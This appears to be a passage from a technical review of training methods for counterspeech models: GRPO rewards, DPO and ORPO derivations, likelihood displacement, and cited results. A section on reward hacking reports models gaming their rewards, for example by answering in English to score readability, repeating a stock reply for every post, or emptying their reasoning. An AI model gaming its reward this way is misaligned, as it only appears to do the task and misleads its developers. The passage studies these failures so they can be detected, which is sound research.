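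$$r_{\text{read}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(L-F)/s}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{(R-F)/s}}$$

Each fraction rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the text gets easier, and $s$ sets how gradual the edges of the range are. With $s = 2$, a text in the middle of the low-literacy range ($F = 90$) gets a reward of 0.99, one at the edge ($F = 80$) gets 0.50 and one outside it ($F = 70$) gets 0.01. A similar curve could make a toxicity limit gradual.

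The other half comes from GPT-4o mini, which rates the reply from 1 to 5 while playing a reader with the target level of literacy. Song and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on existing replies to misinformation so that the models wouldn't refuse the task. They then trained on 80% of the 440 Reddit posts they had collected and generated four replies per post.

The table compares a prompt alone, the prompt with retrieved evidence, and the complete system. Distance measures how far a reply's readability is from the target range, so lower is better.

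| Model | Method | Distance | Politeness | Simulated preference | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 2.74 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| | With evidence | 1.94 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 7B | Prompt | 1.66 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| | With evidence | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 2.06 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
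| Llama 1B | Prompt | 8.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| | With evidence | 9.02 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| | Controlled-Literacy | 1.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The smallest model gained the most. The paper describes Controlled-Literacy as best on every measure for Qwen, but its replies were further from the target readability than those from either simpler method. This is a poor result, since readability made up half the reward.

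The simulated preference hardly changed in the two larger models, possibly because GPT-4o mini gave nearly all replies the same rating, which left GRPO little to compare.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that when a developer adds several uncorrelated rewards together, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If the toxicity reward has a standard deviation of 0.20 within a group, and the stance and argument-quality rewards have 0.05 each, the correlations are 0.94 for toxicity and 0.24 for each of the others. Toxicity then has much more influence than the other two, even though all three are weighted equally.

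To fix this, they normalise each reward within the group before adding them, which makes all three correlations 0.58. But if every counterspeech reply in a group is harmless, normalising could give a meaningless difference between toxicity scores of 0.010 and 0.012 as much weight as a real difference in argument quality.

### Why the supervised start matters

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already sometimes shows. Yu, Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this in *Text Detoxification* (2025) on the related task of rewriting toxic posts in harmless words. Their reward adds a non-toxicity score to a measure of how well the rewrite keeps the original meaning.

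Without further training, Llama 3.1 8B refused 278 of 671 requests. A separate classifier judged nearly all of its rewrites non-toxic, but Yu and colleagues counted refusals as failures, so its success rate was 58%. GRPO alone cut the refusals to 99 and raised the success rate to 78%. Adding a short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO raised the rate to 95%.

Yu and colleagues got better results with less fine-tuning. Their combined score for non-toxicity, meaning and fluency was 69.6 when they used 20% of the supervised data and 67.3 when they used 40%. They suggest that heavier fine-tuning makes the sampled outputs too similar, so more groups have no differences for GRPO to learn from. For counterspeech, fine-tuning on a small set of good replies and then using reinforcement learning may therefore be sensible when labelled data is scarce. Developers who already have pairs of better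 and worse replies can instead use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

### Reward hacking and its signs

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the developer wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised text against the proxy while tracking the gold score.

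*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the proxy score typically keeps rising while true quality improves for a time and then often gets worse. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem. Combining several reward models also helps, since a text that exploits a flaw in one may not score highly on the others. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use Lagrange multipliers to keep each reward within the range where it is still a useful guide to quality.

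One sign of reward hacking is a single reward rising while another falls. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model returned simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time, compared with 69% when training normalised each reward separately.

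Another sign is that replies become more alike. Hong and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to a Llama 2 model already fine-tuned on crowd-written replies from Reddit. Based on their counts, the mean reward for civility rose from 0.49 to 1.28 out of 2, mainly because the share of replies with predicted high incivility fell from 62% to 2%. But the ratio of different words to total words fell from 0.03 to 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.09 for human replies. The model had probably learned to give almost every post the same answer. Its replies still received a higher automatic quality score than the human ones, because each reply was scored separately and repetition across replies didn't affect the score.

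Controlled-Literacy shows a milder form of this. Two experts read 50 of its replies written for readers with high literacy and found that many opened with phrases like "Thank you for sharing". The politeness score for that group rose from 0.35 with a prompt to 0.98, although politeness wasn't part of the reward. The stock opening may explain much of the increase.

Reinforcement learning can also change the length of a model's output. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) describes a system that uses GRPO to detect hateful memes and explain its reasoning. Without a reward for a minimum length, the model learned to shorten its reasoning or leave it empty while still earning high rewards. The length reward penalises only reasoning that is too short, so that the model doesn't learn to pad it.

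Developers can catch much of this by plotting each reward separately, counting repeated openings and scoring the replies with a classifier not used in training, as Yu and colleagues did for toxicity. For counterspeech, they could also swap the replies between posts and recompute the rewards. If the average barely falls, the reward is coming from text that would fit any post. Two of the three scores in CoARL's reward would not change.

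## Training on pairs of better and worse replies

A preference pair is two replies to the same post, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Saying which of two replies is better is often easier than writing a good one or scoring each one. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a model directly on such comparisons. Their method, DPO, doesn't require the model to write new replies during training.

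### Deriving the DPO loss

From here on, $x$ stands for the hateful post together with the requested intent, $y^+$ for the chosen reply and $y^-$ for the rejected one.

The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each reply a hidden reward $r$ and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

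$$\Pr(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the rewards are equal, each reply wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better reply a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The older approach is to fit a reward model to people's choices with this formula, then use PPO to train the language model against that reward model.

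DPO has the same goal as PPO, a high reward without much drift from the reference model:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

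Now define a new distribution that multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it into the minimisation leaves $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is zero only when $p = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible model.

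This formula gives the best model for a known reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given model is best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same post, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the model being trained, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and taking the negative log-probability of the observed choice gives the DPO loss:

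$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, except for an added amount that depends only on the post. That amount doesn't affect comparisons between replies to the same post, because it is the same for all of them.

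### One pair in numbers

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair with these log-probabilities:

| | Reference model | Model in training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −60 | −10 | −1.0 |

The margin between the implicit rewards is 1.2. Since $\sigma(1.2) = 0.769$, the loss is $-\log 0.769 = 0.263$.

At the start of training both changes were zero, so the loss was $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ for every pair, even if the reference model already gave the rejected reply a very low probability. The chosen reply's head start of 8 in this example therefore didn't affect the loss.

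Most of the margin comes from the rejected reply becoming less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen reply had fallen to −44 and the rejected one to −64, so a fall in the chosen reply's probability, called likelihood displacement, can go unnoticed.

The size of each update depends on how wrong the model still is. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r^- - \hat r^+)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

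where $\hat r^+$ and $\hat r^-$ are the implicit rewards. The factor in front of the brackets has a size of 0.05 at the start and 0.023 at a margin of 1.2. If the model had the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, it would be 0.077. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate into poor text.

A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference. The margin has to reach 2.2 for the model to assign a choice 90% probability. This requires the difference between the log-probabilities to change by 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 4.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

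Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both replies from the reference model and asking people to choose between them. If the pairs come from elsewhere, they first fine-tune the model on the chosen replies, so that the reference model isn't too far from the data. Their standard settings are a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.000001.

They also showed that a classifier can choose the better text in each pair. To train GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with a sentiment classifier. Four texts make six pairs, so this gave 150,000 pairs without any human judgements. DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO in this test. A counterspeech developer could do the same with an intent or toxicity classifier, although the trained model would also learn the classifier's mistakes.

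### ORPO and what it saves

DPO normally follows a separate round of supervised fine-tuning and needs probabilities from a reference model. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines the two stages and drops the reference model.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) addresses a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. Training a small model only on the chosen replies from a dataset of conversations also made the rejected replies more likely. The cross-entropy loss rewards the model for learning the general style of the data but has no term that makes the rejected replies less likely. ORPO adds a mild penalty for the rejected replies.

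ORPO first averages the log-probability of a reply over its tokens. With $P_\theta$ for the resulting probability per token, the odds and the loss are

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

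The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen reply. The second compares the two replies, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole reply. *RainbowPO* (2024), which brings several preference methods into one framework, describes averaging them instead as a form of length regularisation.

Suppose both replies in the earlier example are 40 tokens long, about the average in IntentCONANv2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1:

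| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $P$ of the chosen reply | 0.350 | 0.368 |
| $P$ of the rejected reply | 0.287 | 0.223 |
| Odds ratio | 1.34 | 2.03 |
| Fine-tuning term | 1.050 | 1.000 |
| Preference term, times 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
| Total loss | 1.106 | 1.040 |

About three quarters of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning term, although the chosen reply's log-probability rose by only 2 and the rejected reply's fell by 10. In DPO, by contrast, five sixths of the margin came from the rejected reply. ORPO therefore gives much more weight than DPO to keeping the chosen reply likely.

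Hong, Lee and Thorne use odds because they separate two replies more than plain probabilities do. After training, the logarithm of the probability ratio in the example is 0.50, while the logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.71. A loss based on the plain ratio would have to lower the rejected reply's probability further to reach the same value. Hong, Lee and Thorne argue that lowering it further is risky while the model is still learning the task, because it can suppress ordinary words that the rejected reply contains.

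For each pair of replies, DPO needs four passes, because it runs both the model being trained and a reference model on each reply. ORPO needs two, keeps only one model in memory and skips the separate fine-tuning round. The gap can be smaller if a developer computes the reference probabilities once and stores them. If DPO trains a new adapter, the same model with the adapter switched off can also serve as the reference.

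Whether ORPO also gives better text depends on the model. In the original tests, versions of OPT, an older family of open models, were trained on general conversations, and a reward model scored their replies. ORPO's replies scored higher than DPO's 71% of the time for the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but only 42% of the time for the 125-million-parameter one.

With the model Phi-2, ORPO also produced answers to the same request that were more alike than DPO's (mean similarity 0.89 against 0.80), but its answers to different requests were less alike (0.52 against 0.60). This could suit counterspeech, because although a moderator would get fewer real alternatives for one post, there might also be fewer replies that would fit any post.

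### Llama 3 and pairs in four languages

Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* that they were the first to apply DPO to counterspeech. At a workshop in January 2025, they entered a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data.

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* lists 2,384 examples in the dataset, ML-MTCONAN-KN, which covers Basque, English, Italian and Spanish. Each language has 596 examples, with 396 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. Each example contains a hateful message, a human-approved reference reply and five sentences of background knowledge, only some of which are useful for the reply. A model originally wrote the hateful messages, and *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025), the proceedings with the organisers' overview,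 describes them as simple and stereotyped. The dataset has no intent labels.

Wadhwa and colleagues used the reference replies as the chosen replies. For the rejected replies, they asked GPT-4o to write one or two sentences supporting the hateful message without repeating it.

This makes the two sides of a pair very easy to tell apart. The rejected replies aren't counterspeech, although Wadhwa and colleagues hoped they would teach the model to avoid generic, unpersuasive or inaccurate counterspeech. Such pairs most clearly teach the model to oppose the post, which it will usually do already after fine-tuning on reference replies. Because the DPO loss starts at 0.693 for every pair, training still makes the rejected replies less likely. GPT-4o also wrote all of them, so the model could lower its loss by avoiding GPT-4o's style instead of the opinions in the replies. Wadhwa and colleagues list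 the simple prompt as a limitation.

They first used adapters to fine-tune the base version of Llama 3, which had only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version. Based on the validation results, they kept the base model from epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and the instruction-tuned model from epoch 200. They then trained each with DPO for 80 more epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005. That is 500 times the rate Rafailov and colleagues used, although adapters usually need higher rates than full training.

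DPO improved the base model somewhat on the validation data but made the instruction-tuned model worse, so Wadhwa and colleagues submitted only the base model's DPO version. The table shows the official test scores from JudgeLM, an LLM judge that compares two systems' replies to the same post. A system's score rises as it wins more comparisons, so scores can be compared only within a language.

| Language | Base, fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned, fine-tuned | Base with DPO | Change from DPO |
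|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 965.5 | 990.0 | 1191.0 | +23% |
| Basque | 1107.5 | 1158.0 | 1145.0 | +3% |
| Italian | 830.0 | 905.5 | 1004.0 | +21% |
| Spanish | 894.5 | 845.0 | 873.0 | −2% |

The gains in English and Italian are large, but the replies also grew longer, and the judge tended to favour long replies. The gain in Basque is small, and DPO made the Spanish score slightly worse.

The paper's summary is more favourable than these results, saying that the DPO model outperforms the other two on every measure. In Spanish, the DPO model has the lowest scores of the three on all measures of similarity to the reference replies. The instruction-tuned model has a higher judge score than the DPO model in Basque, and more word overlap with the references in English (BLEU of 42.1 against 40.3). The abstract also says that DPO models significantly outperform fine-tuned ones, but doesn't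 mention that one of the two models deteriorated.

It is also unclear which languages the model trained on. According to the abstract, both stages used only English. But the paper mentions about 1,500 lines of training data, which is close to four times 396, and its prompt for the rejected replies refers to Basque data. The workshop organisers also list the system as trained on all four languages. If they are right, the Italian gain came from training on Italian pairs and doesn't show that a preference learned in English carries over to Italian.

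One set of sample replies shows what DPO changed. The post calls Jews "less than animals", and the background sentences include remarks on the equal dignity of human beings and on the futility of defining a supreme being. Both fine-tuned models copied these remarks almost word for word. The DPO model copied them too, but turned the second into a question that accuses the poster of ignorance. Wadhwa and colleagues regard this as more assertive and therefore better. It would be a problem for a system that has to follow a requested intent, because the reply moved towards a question when nobody had asked for one. None of the replies explains what is wrong with comparing people to animals.

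### Prompted models did better in the same competition

The same four teams took the first four places in all four languages, and all of them prompted existing models instead of fine-tuning one. In English, the winner scored 2523.0, more than twice as much as the fifth-place DPO model. The winner used Mistral 7B, a fairly small model, and had it pick out the relevant background sentences before writing.

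Systems without fine-tuning scored 1738 on average across all languages, and fine-tuned systems scored 785. The fine-tuned systems were closer to the reference replies, with a BERTScore of 0.776 against 0.734, as expected from training on those references. Some of the systems with the highest similarity reproduced the background sentences almost verbatim.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fine-tuned systems because two of the four leading teams used JudgeLM to select their replies, and so optimised for the official score. But the winner did not, and its lead is too large to dismiss. With only 396 examples per language, writing a good prompt with relevant facts was probably a better use of effort than preference training, and newer models are likely to have widened the gap.

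The human-approved references scored 1175.5 in English, below the best prompted systems. If the judge's scores are roughly accurate, the human reply in a pair may not always be the better one.

### HiPPrO's second phase

HiPPrO rests on exactly that assumption. After training prefixes for intent and emotion, Kumar and colleagues have the model write a reply to each training post. They then mark the human reply as chosen and the model's own reply as rejected, and continue training the prefixes with ORPO. They also tried DPO on the same system:

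| Version | Intent conformity | Emotion conformity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.928 | 0.705 | 0.111 |
| ORPO | 0.929 | 0.706 | 0.087 |
| DPO | 0.928 | 0.685 | 0.089 |

Intent conformity didn't change, because the model couldn't learn anything about intent from most of the pairs. It already followed the requested intent in about 93% of its replies, so the chosen and rejected replies in most pairs have the same intent.

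Mean toxicity fell by 22% with ORPO and by 20% with DPO, so the choice between them makes little difference here. The pairs didn't target toxicity, but the dataset's rules forbade abusive language in the human replies, so if the model's own replies were a little ruder, the pairs would have reflected that difference.

Whether this drop is statistically reliable is unclear, because two of the paper's tables are hard to reconcile. In one, none of the differences between the versions is significant, and the p-value for toxicity without preference training is 0.929. The test set has 2,971 replies, and toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1. With means of 0.111 and 0.087, an ordinary t-test on the full set would give a p-value of at most about 0.002, even with the widest possible spread of scores. Either the test used different data or a different method, or one of the tables contains an error.

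In the human evaluation, 35 experts ranked 30 replies and preferred HiPPrO to GPT-4 with examples in 85% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. They didn't see replies from HiPPrO without preference training, so their judgements apply to the whole system and also don't show whether that training helped.

ORPO also saves little memory here. HiPPrO trains only its prefixes, so a reference model for DPO would require only a second copy of them. Kumar and colleagues say ORPO's main advantage over DPO is that it needs no reference model, but for this system the benefit is mainly that it needs fewer passes.

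### Pairs that differ only in intent

Neither design isolates the property a developer may want to control. The two replies in a pair by Wadhwa and colleagues differ in opinion, author, style and content, and those in a HiPPrO pair differ in whatever ways the model's writing differs from the human writers'. A better pair would differ only in the property being controlled.

For intent, take the invented post "Refugees only come here for benefits" and a request for a questioning reply:

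- **Chosen:** "What makes you think all refugees come here for benefits?"
- **Rejected:** "It is wrong to say all refugees come here for benefits."

Both replies are polite, address the same claim and are about the same length. The obvious difference is that the first is a question and the second is a denunciation.

The same two replies can make a second pair. If the request is for a denouncing reply, the labels are simply reversed. Using both versions prevents the model from learning that questions are better in general. To see why, suppose the model ignores the request and gives the question a margin of $m$ over the denunciation each time. The combined loss for the two pairs is then

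$$-\log \sigma(m) - \log \sigma(-m)$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$, where it equals 1.386. At $m = 1.2$ it is 0.263 + 1.463 = 1.726. The model can get below 1.386 only by using the request. The same argument applies to length, politeness and every other property of the replies that doesn't depend on the request, since each reply is chosen once and rejected once.

IntentCONANv2 could supply 28,596 such pairs. It has four replies per post, and for each requested intent the other three can serve as rejected replies. That makes 12 pairs for each of the 2,383 posts in the training set.

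Some of these pairs would be unusable. For instance, the "denouncing" reply about Roma people would pass as positive, so marking it as rejected for a positive request would teach the model to avoid a good positive reply. A developer should drop such pairs, for example by keeping only those in which an intent classifier clearly separates the two replies, and should also read a sample.

### Pairs that differ only in toxicity

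For toxicity, the request and the intent stay the same and only the insult changes. Here the request is for an informative reply to the same post about refugees:

- **Chosen:** "That is false, because refugees are people fleeing war or persecution."
- **Rejected:** "That is false, you idiot, because refugees are people fleeing war or persecution."

Both replies make the same argument with the same force, so the model can't lower its toxicity by becoming vaguer. A chosen reply such as "Let's all respect each other" would also have been less toxic, but it would have trained the model to avoid the argument along with the insult.

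In DPO, the shared opening, "That is false", has no effect on the loss. The trained model and the reference model each assign it the same probability in both replies, so its terms cancel. Training acts on the insult and the words that follow it.

A developer can make these pairs by having a model add an insult to a good reply, although a safety-trained model may refuse. Another way is to take a toxic reply that the generator produced and rewrite it in civil language, as Yu and colleagues' detoxification system does for posts. The second method is better because the rejected replies contain the kind of insult that the generator tends to write.

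Sampling several replies and ranking them by toxicity, as Rafailov and colleagues did for sentiment, is simpler but less efficient. If nearly all the samples are harmless, most pairs will have toxicity scores like 0.01 and 0.02, which are too close to show that one reply is better. Pairs with a large gap may also differ in intent or in the strength of the argument.

It makes sense to check each pair automatically before training. The replies in a toxicity pair should have very different toxicity scores but nearly the same intent label, stance and argument quality. The replies in an intent pair should have different intents and low toxicity. Both kinds of pair can go into the same training run, where their proportions work much like the weights in a combined reward. No published test yet shows how much such pairs improve a counterspeech model over the simpler designs, but the reasons HiPPrO's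 intent conformity stayed flat suggest that they would help.

### Preferences from experts

Wadhwa and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both labelled replies as better or worse by their source, without comparing the two replies in each pair. DPO and ORPO can use such labels, but the Bradley–Terry model describes choices made by people who have seen both replies.

More recent work has collected judgements of this kind, mainly to evaluate systems. Nath and colleagues had 30 expert annotators rank replies from FIRE and three trained systems. The annotators preferred FIRE to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion. A full ranking of four replies contains six pairs, so evaluations like this one also produce training data without further labelling. Damo and colleagues had native speakers choose their favourite of four replies, which produced three pairs per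 vote.

The most suitable expert data so far comes from CSEval, a benchmark in which five specialists scored counterspeech from human writers and five systems. They separately scored relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitableness (whether someone could post the reply without editing it). *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) turns part of this data into pairs to test LLM judges. Of the 1,056 hateful messages, 269 have at least two replies, giving 454 comparisons between replies to the same message.

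A developer could use the experts' separate scores, instead of a toxicity classifier, to look for pairs that are equally relevant and coherent but differ in aggressiveness. But there are only 454 comparisons, and only some of them would meet that condition. A developer who trained on them would also need other data for testing. The comparisons may be more useful for checking whether pairs built with classifiers match the experts' judgments.

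LLM judges can provide many more comparisons. For PANDA, the Chinese dataset, Bennie and colleagues generated 17,844 candidate replies, six for each of 2,974 hateful posts, and cut them to 11,896 in a round-robin tournament. The 5,948 eliminated replies could have served as rejected replies. However, the team reports limits to how well an LLM judge scores replies in Chinese, so some of the eliminated replies may have been better than those kept.

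Experts disagree as well, and the basic DPO loss has no way to express that. It treats a reply that won by three votes to two just like one that won unanimously, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. A simple remedy is to count both orders in proportion to the votes. If a share $q$ of the experts preferred $y^+$, the loss at margin $m$ becomes

$$-q \log \sigma(m) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$. With four votes out of five, the best margin is 1.39, and a larger margin raises the loss.

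*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists several variants for soft or noisy preferences, and others that account for how much better the chosen reply is. One of these subtracts an offset from the margin, so a clear-cut pair must reach a larger margin than a close one. With an offset of 1, the loss in the worked example rises from 0.263 to 0.598. In counterspeech, the offset could depend on the difference between the two replies' toxicity scores, so training would separate an abusive reply from a civil one more strongly than it separates two nearly harmless replies.

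## How preference training fails and how to detect it

The loss in preference training measures only how much training has raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. So it can keep falling while the model's replies get longer, less accurate or even friendlier to the hateful post.

### Likelihood displacement

Suppose training continues on the pair from the earlier DPO example, with $\beta = 0.1$:

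| | Reference model | After more training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −45 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −80 | −30 | −3.0 |

The margin is 2.7 and the loss is 0.065, less than a tenth of its starting value of 0.693. But the chosen reply is about 20 times less likely than before training, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

Probabilities sum to one, so the probability that the chosen and rejected replies lost must have gone to other replies, which have no term in the training objective. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this displacement benign if the replies that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

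They produced both kinds by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
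| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless. In the other two, the chosen and rejected answers have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

The reason is that a model scores each token by the inner product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. *MetaSteer* (2026) explains that training on a pair of tokens therefore pushes the state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose training is meant to favour "No" over "Never", and take invented vectors in which the first number stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1), so the difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1). One step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" has risen relative to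 "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most, because "No" is less negative than "Never" and moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves towards "Yes".

The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a classifier identified the refusals, which counted as better. For over 70% of requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, although refusing was the training's only goal.

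A counterspeech model could fail in the same way. If both replies in a pair oppose the post, training could lower the probability of both and raise the probability of replies that support it. Pairs that differ only in intent or toxicity are at risk because their replies are similar by design. Using each reply once as chosen and once as rejected adds to the risk, since Razin and colleagues show that a chosen reply's probability falls further when it is also the rejected reply to another prompt. Nobody has measured this displacement on such pairs, so a developer who uses them should check for it.

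Similar wording is a poor guide to which pairs are dangerous. Pal and colleagues, who proposed a variant called DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested counting the edits needed to turn one reply into the other. Razin and colleagues found that this did not predict displacement, and built a score from the model's internal states instead:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

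$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states as it processes the chosen and rejected replies, respectively. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the probability of the chosen replies always fell more in the groups with higher scores.

### Repairing displacement, and when to leave it alone

One remedy is to drop the pairs with high scores. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more brought the problem back. This remedy discards most of the data. Keeping 5% of the 28,596 intent pairs that IntentCONANv2 could supply would leave only about 1,430.

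Another remedy, used in DPO-Positive, is to penalise the fall directly by subtracting $\lambda \max\big(0, \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big)$ from the difference that DPO multiplies by $\beta$. With $\lambda = 5$, the fall of 3 in the example reduces the margin from 2.7 to 1.2 and raises the loss from 0.065 to 0.263, which pushes training to restore the chosen reply's probability.

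Developers can also add an ordinary fine-tuning term on the chosen replies. In Razin and colleagues' tests, this prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that such a term largely suppressed the fall in the chosen reply's probability, but it did not include a comparison run without the term. The same paper cites a study in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons. It is therefore sensible to fix the data before trying a new loss.

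A falling chosen reply is not always a problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen replies first. Those replies then resemble the model's own samples, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}\right] \approx -\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

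The right-hand side can't be positive, so any movement away from the reference model lowers the log-probability of the chosen replies on average. In the experiments, quality rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the damage from displacement is clearest in mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct. Counterspeech should tolerate some displacement because a hateful post has many acceptable answers. The harm depends on where the probability goes, which can be checked by sampling replies and counting how many support the post or avoid it.

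Comparing only the start and end of training can miss a fall in the implicit reward of the chosen response. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, this reward rose briefly under DPO and then fell to about +2, while the reward of the rejected response fell to −25. A reward of +2 still means the chosen response is more likely than under the reference model, so the comparison would show only a rise.

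### Pairs that DPO gives up on too soon

DPO can also stop learning from a pair while the model still prefers the rejected reply. This happens when the reference model gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the chosen one. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction.

Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected reply. Suppose $\Delta$ is −30 in the reference model and training has raised it to −8. The rejected reply is still about 3,000 times as likely as the chosen one. But the DPO margin depends only on the improvement of 22, which gives 2.2 at $\beta = 0.1$. The weight on this pair has therefore fallen from 0.5 to 0.10, so it has little influence on further training.

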